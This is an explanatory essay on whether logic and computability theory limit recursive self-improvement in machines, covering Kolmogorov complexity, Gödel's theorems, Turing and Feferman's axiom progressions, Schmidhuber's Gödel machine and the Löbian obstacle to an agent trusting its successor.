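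The argument returned later on Twitter in a more careful form. A user called Anton defined intelligence as the ability to predict the world, and argued that a better predictor must be more complex than a worse one. He concluded that no program can output a better predictor than itself, since no program can output a more complex program. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* replies that bad predictors can be extremely complex, because it takes information to specify exactly how they go wrong. A commenter gave the example of two programs that predict the path of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred measured points on the path and joins them with straight lines. The other uses the formula for a parabola, and needs only the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity. The second program is simpler and predicts better. Another commenter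 thought Anton may have meant a program that was already the shortest possible for its level of performance. His argument might work for such a program, but engineers are very unlikely to write one.

In chess, Kolmogorov complexity does not measure ability. A program of a few thousand characters can contain the rules, follow every line of play to its end, and work backwards to find the best move. Given unlimited time and memory, it would play perfectly. But chess has more than 10^44 legal positions, and a computer that examined a billion of them a second would need more than 10^27 years to examine them all. Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it does not measure the improvement from this program to one that plays well within a minute, even though nearly all improvement in chess players is of this kind.

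### Where complexity does set a limit

The bound matters more for prediction. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, studied programs that guess the next digit in an endless sequence of 0s and 1s. He allowed the predictor as much time, memory and data as it needed, and counted it as having learned a sequence if it eventually stopped making mistakes.

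Even so, every predictor fails on some sequence. For any predictor p, we can build a sequence whose first digit is the opposite of p's first guess. We then show p that digit, make the second digit the opposite of its next guess, and continue this way forever. Then p is always wrong, like the predictor wired to the lamp in Popper's problem. A program can print the sequence using only the text of p and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than p.

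A predictor that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to n bits must therefore have a complexity of at least n bits, minus a constant. Legg also proved that it needs little more than n bits. For n = 1,000, about 1,021 bits plus a constant is enough. Such a predictor stores the number of programs of up to 1,000 bits that never stop printing. It runs all programs of up to that length side by side until that many have printed enough digits, then predicts the next digit from one whose output matches the digits seen so far. There are about 2^1001 programs to run, so the predictor is unusable in practice.

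The theorem also applies to predictors that rewrite themselves. A predictor that redesigns itself after every digit is still a single procedure for turning the digits so far into a guess, and its starting text fixes that procedure completely. The limit therefore depends on the predictor's initial complexity, even though it goes on to learn from endless data. No number of rewrites will enable it to learn *every* sequence much more complex than its first version. To exceed this limit, it would need information from somewhere other than the sequence it is trying to predict.

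How much this limit matters depends on which sequences a predictor is likely to meet. A program that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that starts with a billion random digits and then continues with 0s for ever. So a very simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. The sequence that defeats p is made by running p and choosing the opposite of each prediction. There is no reason to expect a natural process to do this, although an opponent with a copy of the program might. If the workings of the brain are computable, people are subject to the same limit.

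### What coin tosses add

The bound on the nth version fails if the program uses random numbers, because P₀ and n are then no longer enough to recover Pₙ. If a program adds a million fair coin tosses to its own text, its complexity will almost certainly rise by nearly a million bits. But Bigelow's objection to Ashby applies here too, since the tosses carry no information about any problem the program is meant to solve.

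Legg's argument also applies to a predictor that sometimes guesses at random. One can estimate how likely it is to guess each digit, then make the next digit the less likely guess. The predictor will then do no better than guessing by coin toss.

"Computability by Probabilistic Machines" (1956), by Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro, proves a much more general result. If a machine with a fair coin has any positive chance of printing a particular endless sequence, then some deterministic machine can print that sequence too. A machine that prints its own tosses will almost certainly print a sequence that no deterministic machine could, but its chance of printing any sequence chosen in advance is zero, so the theorem does not apply to it.

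The proof is easiest when the chance is greater than one half. To find the nth digit, a deterministic machine follows every possible series of tosses, longer and longer. It adds up the probability of all the series that make the original machine print 0 as the nth digit, and does the same for 1. Eventually one total passes one half, and that digit must be correct. If the chance is smaller, some finite series of opening tosses would always raise it above one half, and the designer can build those tosses into the machine.

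The answers to the halting problem, listed in order for every program, form a sequence that no deterministic machine can print. By the theorem, a machine that tosses a fair coin therefore has zero probability of printing it. Coin tosses may still save time. A deterministic machine that follows every possible series of twenty tosses has to follow about a million of them, while a program that tosses the coin follows only one and may be far quicker.

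The one exception is a coin whose probability of landing heads is an uncomputable number. A machine can estimate that number ever more closely from repeated tosses, and so print digits that no deterministic machine could, but the new information comes from the coin. Yudkowsky imagined something similar, a light in the sky whose flashes give the answers to the halting problem. He pointed out that an observer who could not already solve the problem could not know that the answers were right.

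### What a limited observer can learn

By Kolmogorov's measure, a result adds almost nothing if a short program could eventually produce it, even after 10^27 years. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure for observers who don't have that long. They define it in terms of models, meaning programs that assign a probability to every possible set of data. The more probable a model makes the data, the fewer bits it takes to record them with the model's help. Data with a probability of 1/8, for example, take log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Among all the models that run within a time limit T, Finzi and colleagues pick the program P that makes this total as small as possible:

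|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to record the data, X, using the program. The epiplexity of the data is the length of the program that minimizes the sum, and it measures how much structure an observer with that much time can find. The second term for that program is the time-bounded entropy, which measures how much still looks random to the observer.

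A million coin tosses have a time-bounded entropy of about a million bits but almost no epiplexity, because the best model gives every sequence the same probability, and a very short program can do that. A string that alternates between 0 and 1 has almost none of either. Epiplexity is high when the data contain many regularities that take a long program to describe.

Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, these quantities can grow greatly through computation alone. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. Cryptographers conjecture that such generators exist. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if they do, stretching a 256-bit seed into a million digits can raise the time-bounded entropy from about 256 bits to nearly a million. The epiplexity hardly changes, so the computation adds apparent randomness but almost no structure.

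For structure, they rely mainly on experiments. One of these used cellular automata even simpler than the Game of Life. Each automaton is a row of cells, either 0 or 1, and the next value of a cell depends on its present value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so 8 bits are enough to specify any of them. Finzi and colleagues took random rows of 64 cells, applied one rule 48 times, and trained neural networks of the kind used in language models to predict the final row from the first. Each data set had 100 million tokens, the units in which such networks read data. The three rules gave very different results:

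| Rule | New value of a cell | Result of training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | The networks learned it quickly | Low | Low |
| 30 | 1 if exactly one of these holds: the left neighbour is 1; the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | The networks made no progress | High | Low |
| 54 | Changes if either neighbour is 1, otherwise stays the same | The networks kept improving slowly | Medium | High |

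Rule 15 is easy because 48 steps shift the pattern 48 places to the right, and the reversals cancel out. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the networks learned nothing. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns, which the networks gradually learned.

These results depend heavily on the observer. Computing a final row exactly takes only 64 × 48 = 3,072 cell updates, which a short program can do almost instantly for any of the three rules. By the strict definition, an observer with time to run such a program would find little epiplexity and no entropy in any of them. The experiment instead measured how much neural networks learned from these data through ordinary training. Finzi and colleagues' definition allows for this, since it can limit the observer to a certain class of models as well as to a certain amount of computing time. The exact values are also uncertain,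 because their quicker method of estimating epiplexity typically gives figures several times larger than their more rigorous one, though the two methods mostly agree about which data have more.

In another of their experiments, they trained networks on records of the same real chess games in two arrangements, one with the moves followed by the final position and one with the final position first. Swapping the order barely changes the Kolmogorov complexity. But the final position is easy to work out from the moves, while the reverse is much harder. With enough computing power, the second arrangement was harder for the networks to predict, and they also learned more structure from it.

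The measure gives a more sensible account of AlphaZero than Kolmogorov complexity does. The short training program needed thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips to produce the network, whose weights hold megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the values of pieces. For anyone who cannot repeat that computation, the network contains a great deal of information that the program does not. In this sense, a closed mechanism can produce something with more usable information than it started with.

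Finzi and colleagues point out that epiplexity does not measure how useful the structure is for any particular task. More computation also does not always add structure. Models that train on their own output generation after generation can lose much of the variety in the original data, a problem researchers call model collapse.

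## Do the theorems of Gödel and Turing set a ceiling?

The complexity of a predictor's first version limits which sequences it can learn. Logic similarly limits what a machine can prove. An axiom system consists of axioms, which are starting assumptions, and rules of inference, both stated precisely enough that a program can check any proposed proof. A program can therefore list all the system's theorems by checking every string of symbols in order and listing the conclusion of each correct proof.

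In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that every such system cannot prove some truths about whole numbers, if it is strong enough for simple arithmetic and consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation). He began by turning formulas into numbers. Turing used the same method in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939). Each symbol gets a number, and these numbers become the exponents of the primes 2, 3, 5 and so on. If the three symbols of a formula have the numbers 4, 2 and 3, the formula becomes 2⁴ × 3² × 5³ = 18,000. Every number has only one factorisation into primes, so 18,000 stands for no other formula. The claim that one string of symbols proves another then becomes a statement about numbers. With a version of the trick behind self-printing programs, Gödel built a sentence G that amounts to "No number encodes a proof of G in this system."

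If the system proved G, some number would encode the proof. The system could verify this by calculation, so it would also prove that G is false. A consistent system therefore never proves G, which means that G is true.

The system can carry out most of this reasoning itself. It can prove that *if* it is consistent, then G is true. If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem. The halting problem similarly implies that no reliable system can prove, for every program that runs for ever, that it never stops. If one could, we could decide whether any program stops by running it while searching for a proof that it doesn't.

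### Can people see what the machine cannot?

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), took Gödel's theorem as proof that minds are not machines. He argued that a machine has a finite number of starting assumptions and types of operation, so the truths of arithmetic it can produce are the theorems of some axiom system. Adding a random device doesn't help, because it may choose only among valid steps. By Gödel's theorem, then, the machine cannot produce a certain sentence G as true. We can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true, so Lucas concluded that we can do something the machine can't.

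Lucas described this as a game. His opponent names any definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas finds a truth that the machine cannot prove. The opponent might reply with a machine that adds its own Gödel sentence as a new axiom, then adds the Gödel sentence of the enlarged system, and so on without end. Lucas answered that a finite rule generates all these additions. He concluded that "the mind always has the last word" because a machine with that rule is still an axiom system with its own Gödel sentence.

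We can see that G is true only if we can see that the system is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the system is consistent, then G is true, and the machine can prove this too. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made this objection around 1960. Lucas thought that people can properly assert their own consistency, because we treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them. But his game requires him to judge whether any machine his opponent names is consistent, and we are not very good at this. Lucas himself recalled that naive set theory had seemed to be part of common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

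In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion from the argument. He suggested that a person may be a machine but, if so, cannot find out which one. That could easily be true, since nobody has a complete listing of the program their brain runs, if it runs one.

The British mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate. Putnam (1995), reviewing *Shadows of the Mind*, replied that Penrose had overlooked the possibility that mathematicians can see that each rule they accept is correct, but the program that generates exactly those rules is as long as the New York telephone book. We could write down such a program without being able to understand it well enough to know that it never makes a mistake.

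In a reply to his critics, Penrose (1996) restated a newer argument from the second book, which he thought they had mostly missed. Suppose a system F contains every method of proof that people could in principle accept as beyond doubt. A mathematician who is shown F assumes that it describes her, without needing to know that it does. She reasons that her methods are sound, so F is sound, and so is F′, which is F with the added assumption "I am F". The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ cannot prove it. Yet she has derived it from the assumption that she is F, and F′ was supposed to include all such derivations. She concludes that she is not F.

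The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), found this argument more interesting than the older one but blamed the contradiction on a different assumption. The argument assumes that the mathematician is certain her own methods are sound, and Chalmers argued that this certainty leads to contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine. Penrose answered that the contradiction disappears if we consider only claims that a particular program never stops. He described an imaginary reasoner, which by his own account is not a computer, that gets every such claim right and can safely trust itself. The example shows that something other than a computer could have this certainty, but Penrose still needed to show that people have it. People may also lack it, as would a machine that matched all our proofs.

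### A machine that keeps adding axioms

Lucas's opponent had a good idea in proposing a machine that strengthens its own axioms, even though it doesn't win the game. Turing had studied such machines more than twenty years earlier, in the 1939 paper. The construction starts with L₀, the standard axioms for whole numbers, known as Peano arithmetic. Adding the statement that L₀ is consistent gives L₁, adding the statement that L₁ is consistent gives L₂, and so on. Each new system proves something that the one before it could not.

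The process can continue after infinitely many steps. Ordinals extend counting past the whole numbers, and the first one after 0, 1, 2, 3, … is called ω. The system L_ω combines everything that L₀, L₁, L₂ and the rest can prove. Adding the statement that L_ω is consistent gives the system for step ω + 1.

The statement that L_ω is consistent must refer to its infinite list of axioms through some finite description, such as a program that prints them. Different programs can print the same list, and it may be very hard to prove that they do. What the next system can prove depends on the program chosen.

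Turing found that this choice alone can make a true statement provable. He proved that if every whole number passes some test that a program can carry out, then with the right description, the system at step ω + 1 proves that they all pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* points out that the proof doesn't use the infinitely many consistency statements, and gives a simpler trick with the same effect. For example, Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. We can describe a list of axioms as "the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, if Goldbach's conjecture is false, also 0 = 1." If the conjecture is true, the list contains only the usual axioms. But the statement that this list is consistent implies the conjecture, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list. Anyone who adds the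 consistency statement as an axiom can prove the conjecture in a few lines.

Nobody can know that the list contains only the usual axioms without already knowing that the conjecture is true. Turing acknowledged this, writing that his completeness theorem "as usual is of no value", because anyone using this method to prove Fermat's last theorem would be assuming the theorem when choosing the description.

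Turing also hoped to reach statements of the form "for every x there is a y such that …". For these he used a stronger kind of axiom, the assumption that if the system proves a particular statement, that statement is true. In 1962 the American logician Solomon Feferman showed that adding such axioms is not enough, however long the process continues. He then changed the axioms slightly. For each property that arithmetic can express, his new axiom was that if the system can prove for each individual number that it has the property, then every number has it. Feferman proved that for any true statement of arithmetic, some sequence of systems with these axioms reaches it.

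The sequences need not be very long. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, showed that ω + 1 steps are enough for any true statement of the form "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, …". They regard a fixed bound like this as a problem for measuring a theorem's depth by counting the steps needed to reach it. A suitable description can hide almost any amount of difficulty.

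### Who chooses the path?

A machine that works this way must choose a description at every infinite stage. A complete path is a single series of these choices through all the ordinals that a program can describe. Feferman proved that some complete paths reach every truth of arithmetic, but Walsh (2021) explains in *On the hierarchy of natural theories* that identifying such a path is harder than identifying the truths of arithmetic. The logician Torkel Franzén pointed out in a mailing-list message, *Consistency of formal systems*, that Feferman and Clifford Spector had found other complete paths that miss even some truths of the simple "every number passes the test" kind.

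This is the clearest model we have of self-improvement meeting a logical limit, because every part of it is exact. Each version is stronger than the last, the gains never stop, and every truth of arithmetic can be proved along some path. But a program that chooses its own path and never proves anything false still has a ceiling. A single program can list everything that all its versions will ever prove, so the whole process is equivalent to one axiom system and never proves that system's Gödel sentence. Lucas was right at least that each truth of arithmetic can be proved by some machine, but no machine can prove them all.

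A cautious machine might go on to the next ordinal only after proving, with the axioms it already has, that the description of that ordinal is legitimate. In the 1960s, Feferman and the German logician Kurt Schütte independently worked out where the best-known process of this kind ends. It reaches every ordinal below one now called Γ₀, but not Γ₀ itself. Mathematicians who accept stronger assumptions can prove that Γ₀ is legitimate too, so they could tell the machine to go on.

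Turing thought that recognising a legitimate description takes intuition, by which he meant spontaneous judgements that do not come from conscious reasoning and are often but by no means always right. Finding proofs takes ingenuity, which a machine can replace by searching through every possible proof. On this view, a mechanical prover needs an external signal, which comes from someone's intuition.

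The choice is also less arbitrary in practice than the theorems suggest. According to Walsh, the axiom systems mathematicians have found worth studying can nearly always be ranked by strength, and the strong ones agree about arithmetic wherever they overlap. Nobody has defined what makes a system "natural" in this sense, so nobody can yet write the rule into a program. But a program could learn to judge naturalness fallibly, as people do, which is all that Turing's account of intuition requires.

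### Chaitin's limit

In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that for every axiom system that proves no falsehoods, there is a number L such that the system cannot prove K(x) > L for any particular string x. Here K(x) is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, a measure of its information content.

To see why, suppose that 10,000 bits are enough for a program that contains the axioms and a proof checker, searches through all proofs until it finds one that some string has a complexity greater than L, and then prints that string. Let L be 10,100, which takes about 21 more bits to write into the program. If the search ever succeeded, a program of about 10,021 bits would print a string whose complexity was supposedly more than 10,100. That is impossible, so no such proof exists.

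Nearly every sequence of a million coin tosses has a complexity close to a million bits, but this system cannot prove that any particular one does. It can prove the exact complexity of only a finite number of strings.

A closed program that rewrites itself can hardly raise L, because it adds almost no complexity, and the same is true of a fixed rule that adds one axiom after another. A machine could get past the limit by tossing a coin a million times and adding the axiom that the resulting sequence has a complexity of at least 900,000 bits. This axiom would almost certainly be true, but it is very hard to think of a use for it.

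We can therefore learn little about a system's mathematical power from Chaitin's limit. The usual axioms of set theory fit on a page or two, and nearly all of modern mathematics follows from them. They also prove many facts about whole numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot, although both systems are short.

### Rewriting the improver

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a machine cannot escape these limits even by changing the part of itself that makes the changes. A system may rewrite its solver, memory, tests, training method and improver any number of times. If the whole process always ends with the right answer to a yes-or-no problem, then some program could already solve that problem from the start, given unlimited time and memory and access to all the outside resources the system can consult, such as a database or a teacher who answers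 questions.

The proof uses Turing's universal machine. One fixed program can carry out the entire history, because it can store the current improver as text and interpret it. A machine that rewrites its improver is therefore still a single program with access to A, so no such machine can solve the halting problem for programs that consult A.

A new resource can enlarge the class only if it supplies answers that no program with access to A could compute. A finite collection of data never does this, however large, since a programmer could copy the data into the program. So the theorem does not distinguish AlphaZero before training from AlphaZero afterwards, or an empty notebook from a library. This is a very coarse way to measure ability, and Lu notes that staying within the class "places no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement."

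Lu gives the example of an agent with a slow method that correctly solves some problem for every whole number. The agent can save the answers for 0, 1, 2 and so on in a table, and look them up when asked again. It can then quickly answer an ever-growing range of questions, although it never leaves the class it started in. The theorem also gives no reason to think that improvements will be small or need human help.

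Lu's theorem is about selecting the right program. For any single yes-or-no question, a trivial program prints the right answer, since either "print yes" or "print no" is correct. The hard part is choosing correctly for every question in an infinite family. Feferman's path has the same problem, because each truth has a suitable description of axioms but no program can always find it.

### Right answers without proof

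A machine can get further if it can revise its answers. Lu describes a program that judges whether other programs stop. It first answers "never", then runs the other program and changes its answer if that program stops. It changes each answer at most once, and its last answer is always right. This does not solve the halting problem, because there is no general way to tell whether a "never" is final.

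The same policy works for mathematics. A machine could accept every claim of the form "all whole numbers pass this test" and drop a claim when it finds a counterexample. It would eventually hold exactly the true claims of this kind, including the Gödel sentences of all consistent systems. Lucas considered machines that adopt axioms provisionally, and thought that Gödel's method would defeat any that followed a definite rule. But the method needs a program that can list what the machine finally accepts, and no such program exists here. Putnam similarly argued that mathematicians change their minds about what they have proved, so a program that imitated them would have to do the same, and Gödel's theorem does not apply to such programs.

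Such a credulous machine would be unreliable, since it could hold a false belief for a very long time. George Pólya's 1919 conjecture about prime factors first fails at 906,150,257, and other claims must fail much later. Still, the example of this machine shows that Gödel's and Turing's theorems limit what a machine can establish with certainty, but not, in the same way, what it can come to believe correctly.

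### How high is the ceiling, and does it apply to people?

These limits are probably too high to matter for most practical purposes. They all concern infinite families of questions. For any finite set of questions, however hard, there is a program that answers every one, even if it only looks up the answers in a table. Chess is finite, and so is the task of designing the best possible chip with a given number of parts, so the theorems don't rule out any level of skill at either.

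Mathematics comes closer to the limits. Some famous statements, such as Cantor's continuum hypothesis about the sizes of infinite sets, can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. But nearly every working mathematician starts from those same axioms, and a machine that did so could improve for a very long time just by finding proofs faster. It would also have a practical reason to strengthen its axioms, because, as Gödel observed in 1936, a stronger system can have enormously shorter proofs of some theorems that the weaker system could already prove.

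No one has given a good reason to think that people are exempt from these limits. Tests of what people can do will not settle the question either. Lu proves that any finite record of yes-or-no answers could have come from a computable source or an uncomputable one, and the record of every mathematical question that humans have ever answered is finite.

Even if Penrose were right about the brain, we would probably still have limits. In 1939 Turing imagined a machine with an "oracle", a device that instantly answers questions no ordinary machine can decide. The essay *Alan Turing* notes that no human could do what this oracle does, and that Turing's argument applies equally to machines that have one, so they cannot solve the halting problem for machines of their own kind. Penrose himself accepted that Gödel-type arguments apply well beyond computers.

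Gödel was more cautious than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are questions about whole numbers that no human mind could ever answer. He hoped the first was true. If the second is true, mathematicians and self-improving machines have the same kind of ceiling, and a machine could pass every human mathematician long before it reached its own. Feferman, in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought*, finds both Gödel's and Lucas's arguments open to several criticisms.

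## Can a machine know that a change to itself is an improvement?

A machine that improves itself step by step has to tell good changes from bad ones. In his objection to recursive self-improvement, Mahoney also argued that an agent that could reliably test whether another agent was more intelligent would already be that intelligent. If he was right, a machine could exceed its own intelligence only by luck, because it would not recognise a better successor.

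The objection is plausible if judging a successor means working out what it ought to do in every case. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a similar point about prediction. If a parent program could work out what its successor would do in every situation, the successor would not be any smarter than its parent. But there are other ways to judge a successor.

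### Checking can be easier than finding

Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, because 83, the 23rd prime, is the first that divides it. Checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The difference is much greater for large numbers. In 2020 researchers factored a 250-digit number using about 2,700 years of processor time, spread over many machines. A laptop can multiply the two factors in far less than a second.

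A program that can only multiply can therefore test programs that are much better than it is at factoring. It can give each one a hundred large numbers, multiply the factors it returns, and count the correct answers. The test doesn't depend on how the programs work. Similarly, a poor chess player can find out which of two strong chess programs is better by having them play each other.

Not every task is like this. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, gives the example of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, where one only has to look at whether the third peg holds all the disks. But if a machine's aim is to do as well as possible over its whole life, testing a single way of behaving could take its whole life. Mahoney's objection is much stronger for tasks like this, where results come late or are hard to interpret. (Judging research proposals, which a later section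 covers, is often one of them.)

The ability to make further improvements is also hard to check. In *A Formulation of Recursive Self-Improvement and Its Possible Efficiency*, Wang (2018) studied a model with a finite set of programs, each of which proposes others with fixed probabilities. A program's score is the average number of steps it takes to reach the best program. In a small example, program 2 proposes the best program with probability 0.75, so it takes 4/3 steps on average. Program 4 never proposes the best program but proposes program 2 with probability 0.58, so it takes an average of 1/0.58 + 4/3, or about 3.06 steps.

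In simulations with up to about a million programs, the number of steps grew only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of programs. Self-improvement was quick because perfectly accurate scores were available, but Wang had calculated them beforehand, which took longer than trying every program. In practice, people who build self-improving coding agents usually judge them by benchmark scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that these scores do not match an agent's potential for further self-improvement.

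One can also approve a design by reasoning about how it works. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Vingean reflection* that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves against Kasparov, but they had good reason to believe it would play effectively to win, because they understood how it searched. The strictest version of this approach requires a proof.

### The Gödel machine

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a machine that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. It works like this:

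1. The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which deals with the outside world, and a proof searcher. The two share the computer's time.
2. Its axioms describe the hardware, the cost of each operation, the rewards, whatever the designer knows about the world, and the machine's own starting program. (The trick behind self-printing programs makes this last part possible.)
3. A utility function defines the machine's aim. Usually this is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life.
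4. The searcher runs many small programs that write proofs and propose rewrites.
5. It looks for a proof that making a particular rewrite now has a higher expected utility than leaving the program alone and continuing to search.
6. When it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its software, including the searcher and the axioms.

The comparison in step 5 takes into account the time spent thinking. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, it is 8:00 p.m., the agent has no food, and the shops close at 8:30. The agent can prove that it should leave now without first working out the best route.

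It also stops the machine from making a small improvement that would prevent a larger one. Suppose that rewrite A would gain 5 units of reward, but making it now would prevent the machine from finding rewrite B a minute later, which would gain 50. Continuing to search is then worth more than A, so the machine cannot prove that it should choose A, provided its axioms are true. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem is that any rewrite the machine makes has a higher expected utility than waiting for the searcher to find another.

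The theorem assumes that the designer can write the utility function in formal terms and that the axioms are consistent. But consistent axioms can still be false, and a machine with a false axiom about the world could correctly deduce that a disastrous rewrite was the best choice. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly objects that agents that rely on proof must still assume how likely different environments are and that their own memory is reliable. Schmidhuber accepts that real hardware makes errors, and suggests a version of the machine whose theorems are true only with some probability.

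The theorem does not guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some improvements may have no proof from the machine's axioms, and there are environments where it never proves that any rewrite is useful. Search time is probably a bigger problem. In the simplest version of the search, each extra bit in a proof-writing program halves its share of the time. Schmidhuber proves that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the best such program would take alone. But if that program is 200 bits long, about 25 characters of text, the factor is around 2^200, or 1.6 × 10^60.

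Schmidhuber (2009), in *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, was not worried by the limits of proof, because if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either." This seems wrong, because engineers rarely prove that a new design is better. They build and test it, and a machine can do the same, as the Darwin Gödel Machine (described later) does.

### Why proof does not give self-trust

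Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved that an action is safe, and it is deciding whether to build a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It cannot check all the successor's future actions in advance, so it would need to argue in general that the successor will act only on proofs of safety, that whatever these axioms prove is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

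The machine cannot prove the second step. In 1955 the German mathematician Martin Löb showed that if a system proves "if this system proves φ, then φ is true", it also proves φ. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes that a proof system cannot trust itself about a statement "except when it already knows the answer".

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Call the system T, and suppose it proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true". Add the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. But if T does not prove φ, then adding "φ is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. This can happen only if T already proves φ.

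*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), by the mathematician Nik Weaver, gives an example of the gap between proving something and knowing that one could prove it. The example concerns the claim that a number g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If the claim is true for a given g, T can prove it by a finite calculation. If it is false, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including the claim. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T can prove that it proves the claim for every number. Yet if T is consistent, it cannot prove that the claim is true for every number, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

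Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem for self-modifying machines in 2013, and it became known as the Löbian obstacle. It may affect even very simple rewrites of a Gödel machine. Schmidhuber thought it might be easy to prove that the machine should double the speed of part of its proof searcher. But finding proofs sooner is useful only if acting on them leads to good results, and the machine cannot in general prove that this is true of proofs from its own axioms. It would have to show that the change has some other benefit, such as leaving more time for its problem solver.

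### Ways round the obstacle

A machine can trust a successor with weaker axioms. Suppose each system in a series has an axiom that whatever the next system down proves is true. A machine at level 5 can then approve a successor at level 4, which can approve one at level 3, but the machine at level 0 cannot approve any. The series still ends if it starts at an infinite ordinal, because every descending series of ordinals is finite. Each generation would also be able to prove less than the one before.

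Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless series of systems in which each system trusts the next and none is weaker than the one before. But these systems imply something almost certainly false: in one example, that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Another of their constructions guarantees safety only for a certain number of further steps, and the machine cannot determine that number.

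Weaver's solution lets an agent act on statements that are "assertible", a weaker idea than truth. This requires an unusual logic, in which one cannot assume that every statement either is or is not assertible. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the obstacle to three common assumptions about ideal reasoners: they believe whatever follows from their beliefs, they believe everything they can prove, and if they believe something, they believe that they believe it. It offers two logics that avoid the obstacle. Any logic that avoids it must give up or restrict at least one of these assumptions if it lets statements refer to themselves.

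Probabilistic reasoning looks more promising, since Löb's theorem does not apply to it in the same way, but Soares and Fallenstein warn that many of the same difficulties reappeared in early probabilistic logics. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some results for agents that maximise expected utility. It counts an agent as trusting its later self if the agent would not prefer to modify that later self.

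In Demski and colleagues' first result, an agent chooses its response to every possible observation in one calculation. If its reward depends only on what it does, and not on how it thinks, it never strictly prefers to modify itself. But this agent has already worked out all its future decisions, so it has little need to trust a later version of itself. The second result covers an agent that makes one decision at a time, but it requires the assumption that the separate decisions fit together well. Demski and colleagues themselves call the agent's faith in its own decisions "bold and unjustifiable". Both results concern when an agent would leave itself unmodified, not whether it could recognise a better successor.

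Another approach is to require proof that a change will not break what already works, without requiring proof that it is useful. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a programming system that can change its own rules for running programs. A person or language model proposing a change must supply a proof that it only extends the existing rules, and the proof checker Lean checks the proof. In one example, the system accepted a rule that lets a number act as an instruction to multiply, so that (2 3 4) gives 24, while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It refused a change that would have doubled every numerical result.

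The Löbian obstacle is a serious problem only for a machine that requires proof before it trusts a successor. Mathematicians rely on the axioms of arithmetic without using them to prove their own consistency, partly because the axioms have never led to a contradiction. A machine could trust a successor for similar reasons. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a paper by Fallenstein and Soares, says that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. Fallenstein and Soares studied proof because it seemed to be the best available formal model of abstract reasoning about a successor.

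### No certifier is perfect

A certifier is a procedure that decides whether to accept a proposed change as an improvement. It might use proofs, tests or another AI model. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no program can be a perfect certifier, one that always finishes, accepts every real improvement, and accepts nothing else. They also published a version of the proof for Lean, a proof assistant.

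Their proof gives a program a score of 1 if it eventually stops and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. Let p be a program that prints 0, and suppose V is a perfect certifier. Kleene's theorem lets one write a program q that has access to its own text, so q can run V on the proposal to replace p with q. It then prints 0 if V accepts the replacement and 1 if V rejects it. So if V accepts q, it has accepted a change that is no improvement, and if V rejects q, it has rejected a real improvement.

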